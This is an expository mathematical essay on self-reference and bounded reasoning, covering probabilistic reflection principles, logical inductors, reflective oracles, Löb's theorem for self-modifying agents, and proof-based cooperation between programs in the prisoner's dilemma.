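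If a program returned a coherent reasoner's probabilities as exact fractions, the reasoner would automatically have exact self-knowledge. The record of the program's run would prove, for example, that P(L) was 0.3, and a coherent reasoner is certain of anything that can be proved. So L gives a second proof that no such program exists. If no program computes the probabilities, self-knowledge is a separate assumption, and one can ask how much of it is possible.

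L is a relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is also the basis of Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truths. A common response to the liar is to call it undefined, meaning neither true nor false. In an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász objected that the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined and that nothing limits how many sentences are, so many reasonable statements about self-reference lose their truth values too. They proposed giving such sentences probabilities between 0 and 1 instead.

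### Almost exact self-knowledge

In their proposal, the reasoner knows each of its probabilities only to within open intervals, which are ranges that exclude their endpoints. The probabilistic reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on for every interval around 0.3. It doesn't have to be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.3.

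The only possible value of P(L) is now 0.5. If P(L) were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P(L) was between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain of L, which contradicts P(L) being 0.3. If P(L) were 0.9, the reasoner would similarly be certain that L was false, which is also a contradiction. But if P(L) is 0.5, being certain of every interval around 0.5 doesn't settle whether P(L) is below 0.5, so the reasoner can consistently consider it 50% likely that P(L) is below 0.5.

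*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, uses a threshold of 30%. If asked for the sentence's probability, the reasoner would reply that it is almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance of being slightly lower and a 70% chance of being slightly higher. If asked whether the probability is above 0.2999, the reasoner would reply with a definite yes.

"A tiny bit lower" here means lower by less than any positive fraction. No ordinary positive number is that small, so these doubts concern interpretations with extra "numbers", much like the doubts about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. On the ordinary interpretation, L is false, because 0.5 is not below 0.5. The reasoner still gives L a probability of 50%, and further thought would not correct this. One of the draft's authors called this a modest limitation and said that he never relies on exact comparisons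 of decimals when writing code.

The case of L alone shows why suitable probabilities exist. Let x be the actual probability of L, and suppose the reasoner is told every open interval that contains x. It must then give L a probability of 1 if x is below 0.5 and 0 if x is above 0.5, but it may give anything from 0 to 1 if x is exactly 0.5. The graph of these answers is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.5 and a horizontal line at height 0. A suitable x is one that the reasoner can give as its answer, which is a point where the graph meets the diagonal. This happens at 0.5. With exact self-knowledge, a reasoner told that x is exactly 0.5 would have to answer 0, so the graph would have a gap instead of the vertical drop, and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

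*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* sketches the full proof, which does this for all sentences at once. For each coherent P, f(P) is the set of coherent distributions that are certain of every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". This set is never empty, because those statements are all true when the symbol for P is interpreted as P itself. The average of any two distributions in the set is also in it, and f has no gaps like the one in the graph. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some P therefore belongs to f(P). This P satisfies the reflection principle.

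As stated in the first draft, the theorem covered only sentences that don't mention P. A commenter noticed that this made it trivial, since probabilities of 0 and 1 would then be enough. The restriction was a typing error, and the proof already covered sentences like L, which rule out those probabilities.

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding P, and because P is coherent, the inseparability lemma shows that no program can compute it. A reasoner with this P also can't believe that it satisfies the principle. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* reports that being certain of this leads to a contradiction, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* concerns a stronger limit, which rules out even a probability of 1%.

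Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1", and suppose the reasoner gives a 1% probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. If that claim is true, P(G) must be 1, because with any lower value the reasoner would be certain that P(G) was below 1, and so certain of G. It therefore gives at least a 1% probability to "P(G) is 1". If P(G) were lower, it would give that statement a probability of 0, so P(G) is in fact 1. But then it is certain of G, and so gives "P(G) is 1" a probability of 0, which contradicts the earlier minimum of 1%. Yudkowsky and his coauthors had hoped the principle would help with a similar obstacle, from Löb's theorem, to trusting one's own proofs.

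Another commenter found that the principle also permits bad decisions. Let H be "my probability for H is below 0.1", so that P(H) has to be 0.1. An agent can choose option A, which pays \$10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, or option B, which pays \$5. Option A looks worth \$9. Yet an agent whose probabilities satisfy the principle can still choose B, because it is almost certain that it will choose B and believes that H would be more than 50% likely if it chose A. The principle allows this because it barely constrains the agent's beliefs about events to which the agent gives a probability of zero.

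Philosophers have weakened principles of self-knowledge in other ways. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* argues that these principles should refer to truth. On this view, if "my probability for φ is at least 0.3" is true, the reasoner must be certain that its probability for φ is at least 0.3. "True" has a technical sense here, in which neither a sentence nor its negation has to be true. Some sentences then have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

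### Prices that settle on the threshold

The version of L for logical inductors includes a date and reads "my price for this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows, a result they call paradox resistance.

If the price on day n were 70 cents, the sentence would be true, and a trader who bought a share would gain 30 cents. If the price were 90 cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader could sell a worthless share for 90 cents. Because traders' orders are continuous, the market can settle on a price so close to 80 cents that no polynomial-time trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on. To such a trader, the price looks 80% likely to fall just below 80 cents. If that looked 85% likely, the trader would buy.

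Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to talking with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this same claim a probability below 80%. As you become confident that the claim is true, you have reason to doubt it, and vice versa. By 10 a.m. your probability is so close to 80% that you can't predict whether the scanner will show a probability below 80%.

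An inductor's knowledge of its other prices is imprecise in the same way. For each sentence listed by a fast program, there is a claim that the sentence's price on day n is between 40 and 60 cents. The inductor's price for this claim tends to \$1 on days when the sentence's price is inside the range by some small margin, and to zero on days when it is outside by that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as n grows, but there is no guarantee at the edges of the range. The reflection principle's open intervals leave out the edges too, but here the margin depends on the day.

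Unlike L, each dated sentence can eventually be checked. After day n, anyone with enough time can rerun the market's calculation and see whether the price was below 80 cents.

The theorem also shows that being hard to exploit can conflict with being accurate. If the price were 79 cents every day, every one of these sentences would be true and the price would always be off by 21 cents. Prices that hover around 80 cents and are just below it on 80% of days are off by about 20 cents on those days and about 80 cents on the rest, for an average of about 32 cents. The constant price is more accurate, but a trader could gain 21 cents a day from it forever.

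### Oracles that toss coins

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano, uses randomness to handle self-reference. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program print 1 with probability above p?" The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

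A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always print 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always print 1. A consistent oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

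With an oracle's help, a program can find its own probabilities to any accuracy by asking whether a probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. If a question tests the exact value, the oracle answers randomly, but either answer leaves that value at an endpoint of the remaining range, so the search still closes in on it. The program can't establish the exact value, however, because the oracle can also answer yes to "is it above 1/2?" when the probability is exactly 1/2.

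If a program runs forever without printing anything, the oracle may answer as if the program printed 1 with any probability, so its answers don't have to reveal whether a program halts. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike and colleagues, proves that some reflective oracle is computably approximable (or "limit-computable"). It also proves that reflective oracles can't be used as halting oracles, because the random answers remove too much information.

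However, reflective oracles aren't computable. If they were, a program could compute, to within 1/4, the probability that an oracle answers yes to "does this program print 1 with probability above 1/2?" It could then correctly predict what any ordinary program that halts will print, and make some guess about every program that doesn't halt. That would solve the Consistent Guessing Problem, which no program can solve.

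The main use of reflective oracles so far is in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to the strategy the other is using. A suitable set of strategies for the players to consider is hard to find, because it must include each player's best strategy, which itself depends on the player's beliefs about the others. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with any reasonable beliefs over the set.

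If the players know the game and repeat it forever, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A similar result holds if they don't know the game but use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act for a while as though it were true. For any margin, the probability that such a player is within that margin of its best response tends to 1.

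Wyeth and colleagues show that all these strategies are computably approximable, so a finite player could use an estimate but wouldn't know how accurate it was. The do-the-opposite example needs only a fair coin, not the oracle.

### A predictor with a deadline

Much of this changes if the reasoner is a program that has to answer within a fixed time. Let L be the sentence "the number this program is about to return, to three decimal places, is below 0.500". L is true if the program returns 0.300 and false if it returns 0.500. Neither case is a contradiction, because the program doesn't have to be certain of its answer before returning it. It can return 0.500 and become certain a second later that L was false. The contradiction required a reasoner that was certain of its exact probability for L and had already drawn every conclusion from that certainty.

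The program still can't give a good answer for L. If its answer is below 0.500, L is true and the answer is off by more than 0.5. If its answer is 0.500 or higher, L is false and the answer is off by at least 0.5.

This limit applies to every predictor with a deadline, even if the question doesn't mention probabilities. Suppose a predictor has T steps to predict whether a program will print 0 or 1, and let D be the do-the-opposite program for that predictor. Like the earlier reasoner with a billion steps, the predictor is wrong about its do-the-opposite program, and D finishes soon after step T. This argument doesn't use an infinite limit, an unproved assumption about consistency or an unbounded search.

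A predictor with 10T steps can run D to the end, but there is a new D that it gets wrong. No program is unpredictable for every predictor, and for any finite list of programs that halt, a predictor with a large enough budget can be right about all of them. But no predictor can be right about all the programs that take slightly more steps than it has.

Adding D's answer to the predictor as a special case doesn't help much either. The new predictor is right about the old D, which still contains the old predictor, but one can build a new D that contains the new predictor. One can also make as many variants of a do-the-opposite program as one likes by adding useless lines to it.

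If the predictor returns the probability that D prints 1, and D prints 1 unless that probability is above 1/2, then answering 1/2 avoids false confidence but is still off by 0.5. It also doesn't make the predictor well calibrated, because if the predictor answers exactly 1/2 for a thousand variants of D, all thousand print 1. If it then moves to 51%, the next thousand all print 0. For about half of the programs to print 1 when it answers roughly 50%, its answers have to move slightly above and below 1/2, as the logical inductor's prices do around 80 cents. Anyone with enough time to run the predictor can still predict what all of these programs print.

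A predictor that tosses coins can do better if D doesn't have access to the same tosses. Suppose the predictor chooses 0 or 1 with a fair coin each time it runs. D runs the predictor once and prints the opposite of its answer. A user who runs the predictor separately gets a fresh toss, so the user's prediction is right half the time instead of never. If the coin is a pseudorandom generator and D has the seed, D gets the same answer as the user, and the prediction is always wrong again. The reflective oracle's random answers have to be independent for the same reason.

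### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Goldbach's conjecture is true or false regardless of the probability a reasoner assigns to it, as are claims about the digits of π and almost everything else that mathematicians try to prove. A sentence's dependence on the reasoner's own probabilities matters mainly when the reasoner is predicting its own choices or the behavior of agents who respond to its predictions.

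Matching pennies is the simplest case. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Like D, the second player tries to do the opposite of what the first predicts. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if each player tries to win by simulating the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever. They compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think.

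With finite budgets, the result can depend on who has more computing time. If one player's program takes a billion steps and never tosses a coin, an opponent with a copy of it and ten billion steps can run it and win every round. Two players with equal budgets can't both simulate each other to the end. A player with a private fair coin wins half the rounds on average without simulating anyone, whatever the opponent's budget. The game's Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose by tossing such a coin.

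Predictions can also support each other. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road will both keep left if each expects the other to, and the same is true of keeping right. The corresponding sentence is M, "my probability for M is above 0.5". A reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle can give M a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it has too many consistent answers instead of none. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* sketched how players who choose the best action according to such probabilities reach a Nash equilibrium, and thought that every equilibrium could arise from some choice of probabilities. If so, the principle alone doesn't determine which equilibrium a player should expect.

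Public forecasts often affect what they predict, but usually less abruptly than the reasoner's probability for L affects whether L is true. Suppose an app predicts what share of drivers will use a bridge, and the higher the prediction, the more drivers avoid the bridge. If the app predicts a share of x, the actual share is 0.9 − 0.8x. If it predicts 90%, only 18% of drivers use the bridge, but if it predicts 50%, then 50% do. A correct prediction exists whenever the response changes continuously with the prediction, for the same reason that the logical induction algorithm can find prices when the traders' orders change continuously with prices. L has no correct prediction because its truth value switches at a single probability.

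Measurement error can also smooth out the switch. Suppose the friend's brain scanner is off by up to one percentage point in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If you assign a probability of 79.4% to the scanner reading below 80%, the chance that it does so is also 79.4%, so your belief is correct. Your remaining uncertainty about the reading is ordinary uncertainty about a noisy instrument.

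An abrupt response to the reasoner's probabilities is most likely to come from an opponent who can run the reasoner's program. Suppose a spam filter deletes any message to which it assigns more than a 50% probability of being spam. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test each draft and rewrite it until the filter's estimate falls to 49%, then send it. The filter is wrong about every message this spammer sends, and each test takes no longer than the filter needs to check a message. Giving the filter more time doesn't help if the spammer gets a copy of the new version. Keeping part of the filter secret, or choosing the threshold at random for each message, at least prevents the spammer from knowing in advance which drafts will get through.

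## Trusting one's own proofs

Mathematicians often use lemmas whose proofs they have forgotten. They remember only that they proved them, and assume that whatever they have proved is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal theory generally cannot prove this assumption about itself. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then φ" only if it also proves φ.

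Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. Someone with no idea whether it is true might still claim that if Peano arithmetic can prove it, it is true. But by Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic could prove that claim, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. If the hypothesis is replaced by "0 = 1", the claim amounts to saying that 0 = 1 isn't provable, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This special case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

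Löb's proof uses three facts about provability:

- If A is provable, then so is "A is provable", because one can write out the proof of A and check it.
- Peano arithmetic proves that if A and "A implies B" are provable, then so is B.
- Peano arithmetic can prove the first fact about itself.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". The proof then has four steps.

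1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then "ψ is provable" is provable too, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. Peano arithmetic can follow this argument, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
2. By assumption, Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ". It therefore proves "if ψ is provable, then φ".
3. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so Peano arithmetic has now proved ψ.
4. It therefore also proves "ψ is provable", and φ follows by step 2.

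*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the corresponding assumptions about knowledge or belief make several standard logics inconsistent once those logics include self-referential sentences. It proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, considered what Löb's theorem means for a program that builds its own replacement. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only if it has proved in Peano arithmetic that doing so is safe. Before it can hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that the successor will open a valve only when doing so is safe.

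The program can't predict which valves the successor will open. It can predict only that the successor will have a proof of safety for each valve it opens. So the program needs to prove "if there is a proof that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening valve 7 is safe", and the same for every other valve. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves such a statement only for valves that it already proves safe to open.

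The program could add these sentences as new axioms. This is harmless if "proof" still means a proof in Peano arithmetic, but then the successor can't use the new axioms in its proofs. If "proof" includes proofs that use the new axioms, Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged theory, which then proves that every valve is safe to open, even one that would flood the plant. If the program accepted "if it is provable, then it is true" in this way for every sentence, it could prove anything.

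*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, suggests letting the successor think but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code a program may rewrite. If the original program keeps control of the valves, it can check each of the successor's proofs before acting. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so a slow program could supervise a much faster one, but it could never hand over control.

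### The price of a consistency proof

The impossibility disappears if proofs have a maximum length. For any particular φ and k, Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ". If φ has such a proof, φ is a theorem, so the implication follows. If it doesn't, Peano arithmetic can prove the implication by a check of every string of up to k characters, which shows that none of them proves φ. However, this brute-force check is infeasible even for k = 1,000.

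Logicians have found much shorter proofs for the case where φ is "0 = 1". The implication is then Cₙ, the statement from the discussion of uniform coherence that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked whether a theory can prove its own Cₙ in a number of characters polynomial in n. Pudlák (2016) reviews the answer, much of it from his own earlier work, in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*.

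Peano arithmetic and the usual axioms of set theory each have a short proof that none of their own proofs of at most n characters ends in "0 = 1". Formulas in a proof of n characters have at most n characters themselves, which limits their complexity. A theory can define truth for formulas of limited complexity, although Tarski's theorem rules out defining it for all of the theory's formulas at once. The theory can then prove that the axioms used in such proofs are true, that each step preserves truth, and that "0 = 1" isn't true. For some theories with finitely many axioms, the length of this argument is only proportional to n, if the proof system has a rule for naming an object already known to exist ("let c be such a number").

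Friedman also proved a lower bound of n to some positive power, which Pudlák later improved to about n/(log n)² for proof systems with the naming rule. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's. Let δ be the sentence "δ has no proof of up to n characters". If δ had such a proof, checking that proof within the theory would refute δ, and the theory would be inconsistent. So in a consistent theory, every proof of δ is longer than n characters. But δ has a short derivation from a finite consistency statement, so every proof of that statement must be long too.

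If we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, a proof that no contradiction can be derived in a million characters or fewer is itself between about 2,500 and a million characters long. A proof of moderate length can therefore replace checking exponentially many strings.

The plant's program can use the same result for its valves. Consider Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "valve 7 is not safe to open". Any proof in Peano arithmetic that valve 7 is safe would give a slightly longer proof of a contradiction in this enlarged theory. The polynomial upper bound also applies to the enlarged theory, so the enlarged theory can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction up to that length. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that if valve 7 isn't safe, there is no proof of up to k characters that it is. This is the implication the program needed, limited to proofs of up to k characters.

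A reasoner may need much longer proofs to approve a more powerful successor. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that another theory S is consistent, then S can't prove T's finite consistency statements in polynomial length. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) discusses the case where T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. Nobody is likely to prove the conjecture soon, because it implies that P ≠ NP. Some additions to S don't require such long proofs, though. Pavel Hrubeš constructed a true sentence that S can't prove, even though S can prove the finite consistency of S plus that sentence in polynomial length.

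None of these proofs is evidence that Peano arithmetic is sound. An inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, and Pudlák notes that a consistency proof is useless unless we already believe the theory it uses is consistent. Such a proof only helps when a program that already relies on Peano arithmetic hands over control to a successor that relies on it too.

### No discount for bulk

A program might try to save effort by proving one general statement that covers every proof length. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. The general statement is "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". Critch showed, in a bounded version of Löb's theorem, that if a theory proves this statement and f grows fast enough, then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some number k̂.

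How fast f has to grow depends on how many characters the theory needs to prove that a proof exists. Suppose that whenever a statement A has a proof of at most n characters, the theory needs at most E(n) characters to prove that A has such a proof. Then for every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k). The logarithm appears because substituting a particular k into a general theorem takes about as many characters as k has digits. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in well-designed proof systems, in which case f(k) = (log k)² grows fast enough.

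The proof follows Löb's, with a limit on length at each step. The theorem concerns all k above some unspecified k̂, but the same steps work for a single k. Suppose a theory proves, in m characters, that φ holds if φ has a proof of at most k characters. If E(n) is proportional to n and k is larger than a certain multiple of m, with some allowance for the length of φ, then Löb's steps all fit within the limit and the theory proves φ.

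So if the theory can't prove φ, the length of its proof of "if φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ" must be at least some fixed fraction of k. This fits Pudlák's bounds. A bounded program can trust proofs that it hasn't seen, but its argument for trusting them can't be much shorter than the longest proof the argument covers.

### Two programs that cooperate

Critch's main application is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, so the standard prediction for a single round between strangers is that both defect.

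The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code first. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy that differs by a single comment. Critch's FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Let A and B be two such programs, perhaps in different programming languages, with search limits set by m and n. A searches all proofs of up to m + G(length of B's code) characters, and B searches all proofs of up to n + G(length of A's code) characters. G allows extra length because proofs about long programs tend to be long. If E(n) is proportional to n, we can take f(k) = (log₂ k)² and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ².

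It may seem that each program will wait for proof that the other cooperates until both run out of proofs to check, and then defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked about two identical FairBots either predicted this or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In fact, A and B cooperate if m and n are large enough:

1. Let p(k) be the claim that A and B cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above k.
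2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that A cooperates with B. This proof has at most about 4f(k) characters, plus a few times the number of digits in m and n.
3. That is within B's search limit, so B finds the proof and cooperates. By the same reasoning, A finds a proof that B cooperates, and it cooperates too. So p(k) is true.
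4. The theory can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself for all sufficiently large k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it therefore proves p(k) for every k above some k̂.

Each program finds the proof of cooperation by searching, so neither needs to be given Löb's theorem. An opponent can't exploit either program by defecting, because neither cooperates without a proof that the opponent will too.

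So a limit on proof length doesn't remove the effect that Löb discovered. But these programs are far from practical, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 binary digits, and a program that must try them all will never finish. Nobody knows how large k̂ is either. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) poses this as an open problem and suggests using a repaired version of Critch's cooperation argument to calculate a threshold for one specific proof system.

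Levine also describes an approach that doesn't use proofs. Each program simulates its opponent and bases its action on the result, but with a small probability it acts without simulating anyone. If that probability is 5% and each simulated program follows the same rule, a chain of simulations contains about 20 programs on average. This takes far less computation than an exhaustive proof search.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes the earlier proof-based results more rigorous. It specifies a concrete proof system and uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the paper's results, including FairBot's cooperation with itself for large k. A few other results depend on an open question about proof length, and for those the paper verifies only what would follow from each answer.

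They also settle a case that *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left open, in which FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In the new proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the system proves only true statements, so if FairBot cooperated, both programs would. FairBot therefore defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever the search limit. This argument has no unknown threshold, but it depends on a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically.

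Programs may also be unsure which opponent they face. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that cooperate if they can prove cooperation for enough of the opponents they consider possible, weighted by probability. They measured the available information on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). In one set of simulations, programs that required 80% of the probability all ended up defecting at an information level of 0.47 and all ended up cooperating at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full information. If such a program has less than full information, an opponent may be able to exploit it, because the proofs it finds may be about the wrong opponent.

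### A tall enough stack

The plant's program can also approve a successor by reasoning in a stronger theory than the successor will use. Let level 0 be Peano arithmetic. Level 1 adds the axiom "if level 0 proves φ, then φ" for every φ, level 2 adds the same axioms about level 1, and so on. A program that reasons at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98. After 100 handovers, the last program can still prove that valves are safe, but it can't approve a successor this way.

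In 2016, an anonymous reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker assessing MIRI's research, proposed repeatedly adding axioms like these. The reviewer thought that this, or a modular design in which a program improves only certain parts of itself, would be easier than MIRI's usual approaches. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied for MIRI that it had tried a modular approach and failed. He agreed that finite approaches "help in a sense", but thought they treated a symptom. He said MIRI wanted to use the obstacle to learn why the best available models of abstract reasoning can't handle reasoning about themselves. It had no arithmetical agents that it wanted to run, and it wasn't just refusing to pick a big number.

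For a program that only needs to keep a plant running, a large finite number of levels seems good enough. A program that replaces itself every second for a century needs about 3 billion levels. A few lines of code can describe all of their axioms, and the number of the current level has at most ten digits. Soares doesn't give an example of a task that a bounded program couldn't do with a tall enough stack.

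The stack has drawbacks. Its designers have to trust the top level from the start. Programs at the same level also can't fully trust each other's unseen proofs, so a thousand of them would have to exchange their proofs or rank themselves. They could still trust each other's proofs up to a fixed length by doing the extra work that Pudlák calculated.

Agents don't have to lose a level at each handover. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves give two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a level chosen at the start.

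### Expecting to be right later

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can trust its later opinions without being certain that they will be right. The paper also sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

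Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust theorem for logical inductors, which is number 11 on their list of desiderata. Roughly, an inductor assigns φ a probability of at least about 90%, conditional on its price for φ being above 90 cents on some later day. For example, if today's price for "the later price of φ will be above 90 cents" is 50 cents, today's price for "φ is true and its later price will be above 90 cents" should be at least about 45 cents.

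If the second price were only 30 cents, a trader could buy one share at that price and sell nine tenths of a share in the claim about the later price for 45 cents. If the later price turns out to be 90 cents or less, both holdings are worthless and the trader keeps the 15-cent difference. If it is above 90 cents, the trader owes 90 cents, but the share it bought is now worth as much as a share of φ and can be sold for more than 90 cents, so the trader again gains at least 15 cents. The actual theorem blurs the threshold slightly. This keeps the trader's orders continuous and also prevents a contradiction from sentences about the inductor's own prices.

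The inductor can also become confident in finite consistency statements without proving them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's price on day n for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) characters" tends to \$1 as n increases. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, the sentence for day 100 covers all proofs of up to 2¹⁰⁰ characters, which is more than 10³⁰.

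Both results concern the limit as n grows, so on any particular day an inductor may distrust its later prices, or trust later prices that turn out to be nonsense. A trader with a limited budget can't force an early correction, for the same reason as when proofs arrive late. Suppose the later day is always 2n and the trader can afford only one such trade at a time. It then makes only 20 trades in the first million days and gains about \$3, even if the inductor distrusts its later prices on every one of those days.

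## Coherence that costs too much to compute

A reasoner with limited time can drop most of the requirements that made coherence uncomputable. It can set arithmetic aside, ignore every sentence containing "for every", and require only that its probabilities for a fixed list of sentences be consistent with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A program can check any such list by brute force, but if the list is built from 100 basic claims, the program has to go through 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false.

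*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem of checking such lists to George Boole. Several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson brought it to computer science in 1986. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method is fast on every list. This limit applies to finite lists and doesn't depend on an infinite future or unbounded proofs, so a deadline doesn't remove it.

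### Three digits of π

Take three far digits of π that nobody has computed, and suppose a reasoner gives 90% to each of these sentences:

- Exactly one of the first and second digits is odd.
- Exactly one of the second and third digits is odd.
- Exactly one of the first and third digits is odd.

Any two of these probabilities are coherent together, because propositional logic allows any two of the sentences to be both true, both false, or one true and one false. But the three sentences can't all be true, because at least two of the three digits must be both odd or both even.

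A bookie can therefore sell the reasoner one share in each sentence at 90 cents and collect \$2.70. If the digits are all odd or all even, no share pays out and the bookie keeps everything. Otherwise exactly two of the sentences are true, so the bookie pays \$2 and keeps 70 cents. To prevent this, the three probabilities must sum to at most 2, as they do if each is two thirds. (Coherence relative to Peano arithmetic would require each to be 0 or 1.)

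### Exam timetables

In general, a list assigns a probability to each of m sentences about n basic claims. The list is coherent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false so that each sentence's probability equals the total weight of the combinations that make it true.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues point out that if this is possible at all, it is possible with at most m + 1 combinations. Three are enough to give each sentence about the digits a probability of two thirds: one in which only the first digit is odd, one in which only the second is, and one in which only the third is, each with weight 1/3. Anyone given the right combinations can quickly check that they work, but finding them may be much harder.

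If every sentence on the list has probability 1, checking coherence means checking whether all the sentences can be true together. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. It becomes easy if every sentence is an "or" of at most two basic claims or their negations. Georgakopoulos and colleagues use graph colouring to show that checking whether probabilities are coherent remains hard even under this restriction.

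Suppose a college has to fit its exams into three slots, morning, afternoon and evening, so that no student has two at once. A reasoner gives each exam probability 1/3 of being in each slot. The reasoner is also certain that no exam is in two slots, and that no two exams with a student in common are in the same slot. If these probabilities are coherent, a working timetable exists, because each exam's three probabilities add up to 1 and the slots exclude one another, so every outcome with positive probability puts each exam in exactly one slot, without clashes. Conversely, if a working timetable exists, rotating its slots gives two more, and giving each of the three timetables probability 1/3 produces exactly the reasoner's probabilities. A fast way to check coherence would therefore quickly determine whether a given college's exams fit into three slots, which is an NP-complete problem.

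A bookie who has sold shares in hundreds of sentences like those about the digits of π also faces a hard problem. To be sure of a profit, the bookie has to know the largest possible payout, which means labeling each digit odd or even so that as many of the sold shares as possible pay. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-complete too. A reasoner can therefore be open to a sure loss that no bookie can find.

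### Making up one's own probabilities

This limit assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, whereas the do-the-opposite argument against predictors with a deadline doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. The limit also concerns only the hardest lists of claims. Twenty basic claims, for example, have only about a million combinations of true and false, which a laptop can check in seconds.

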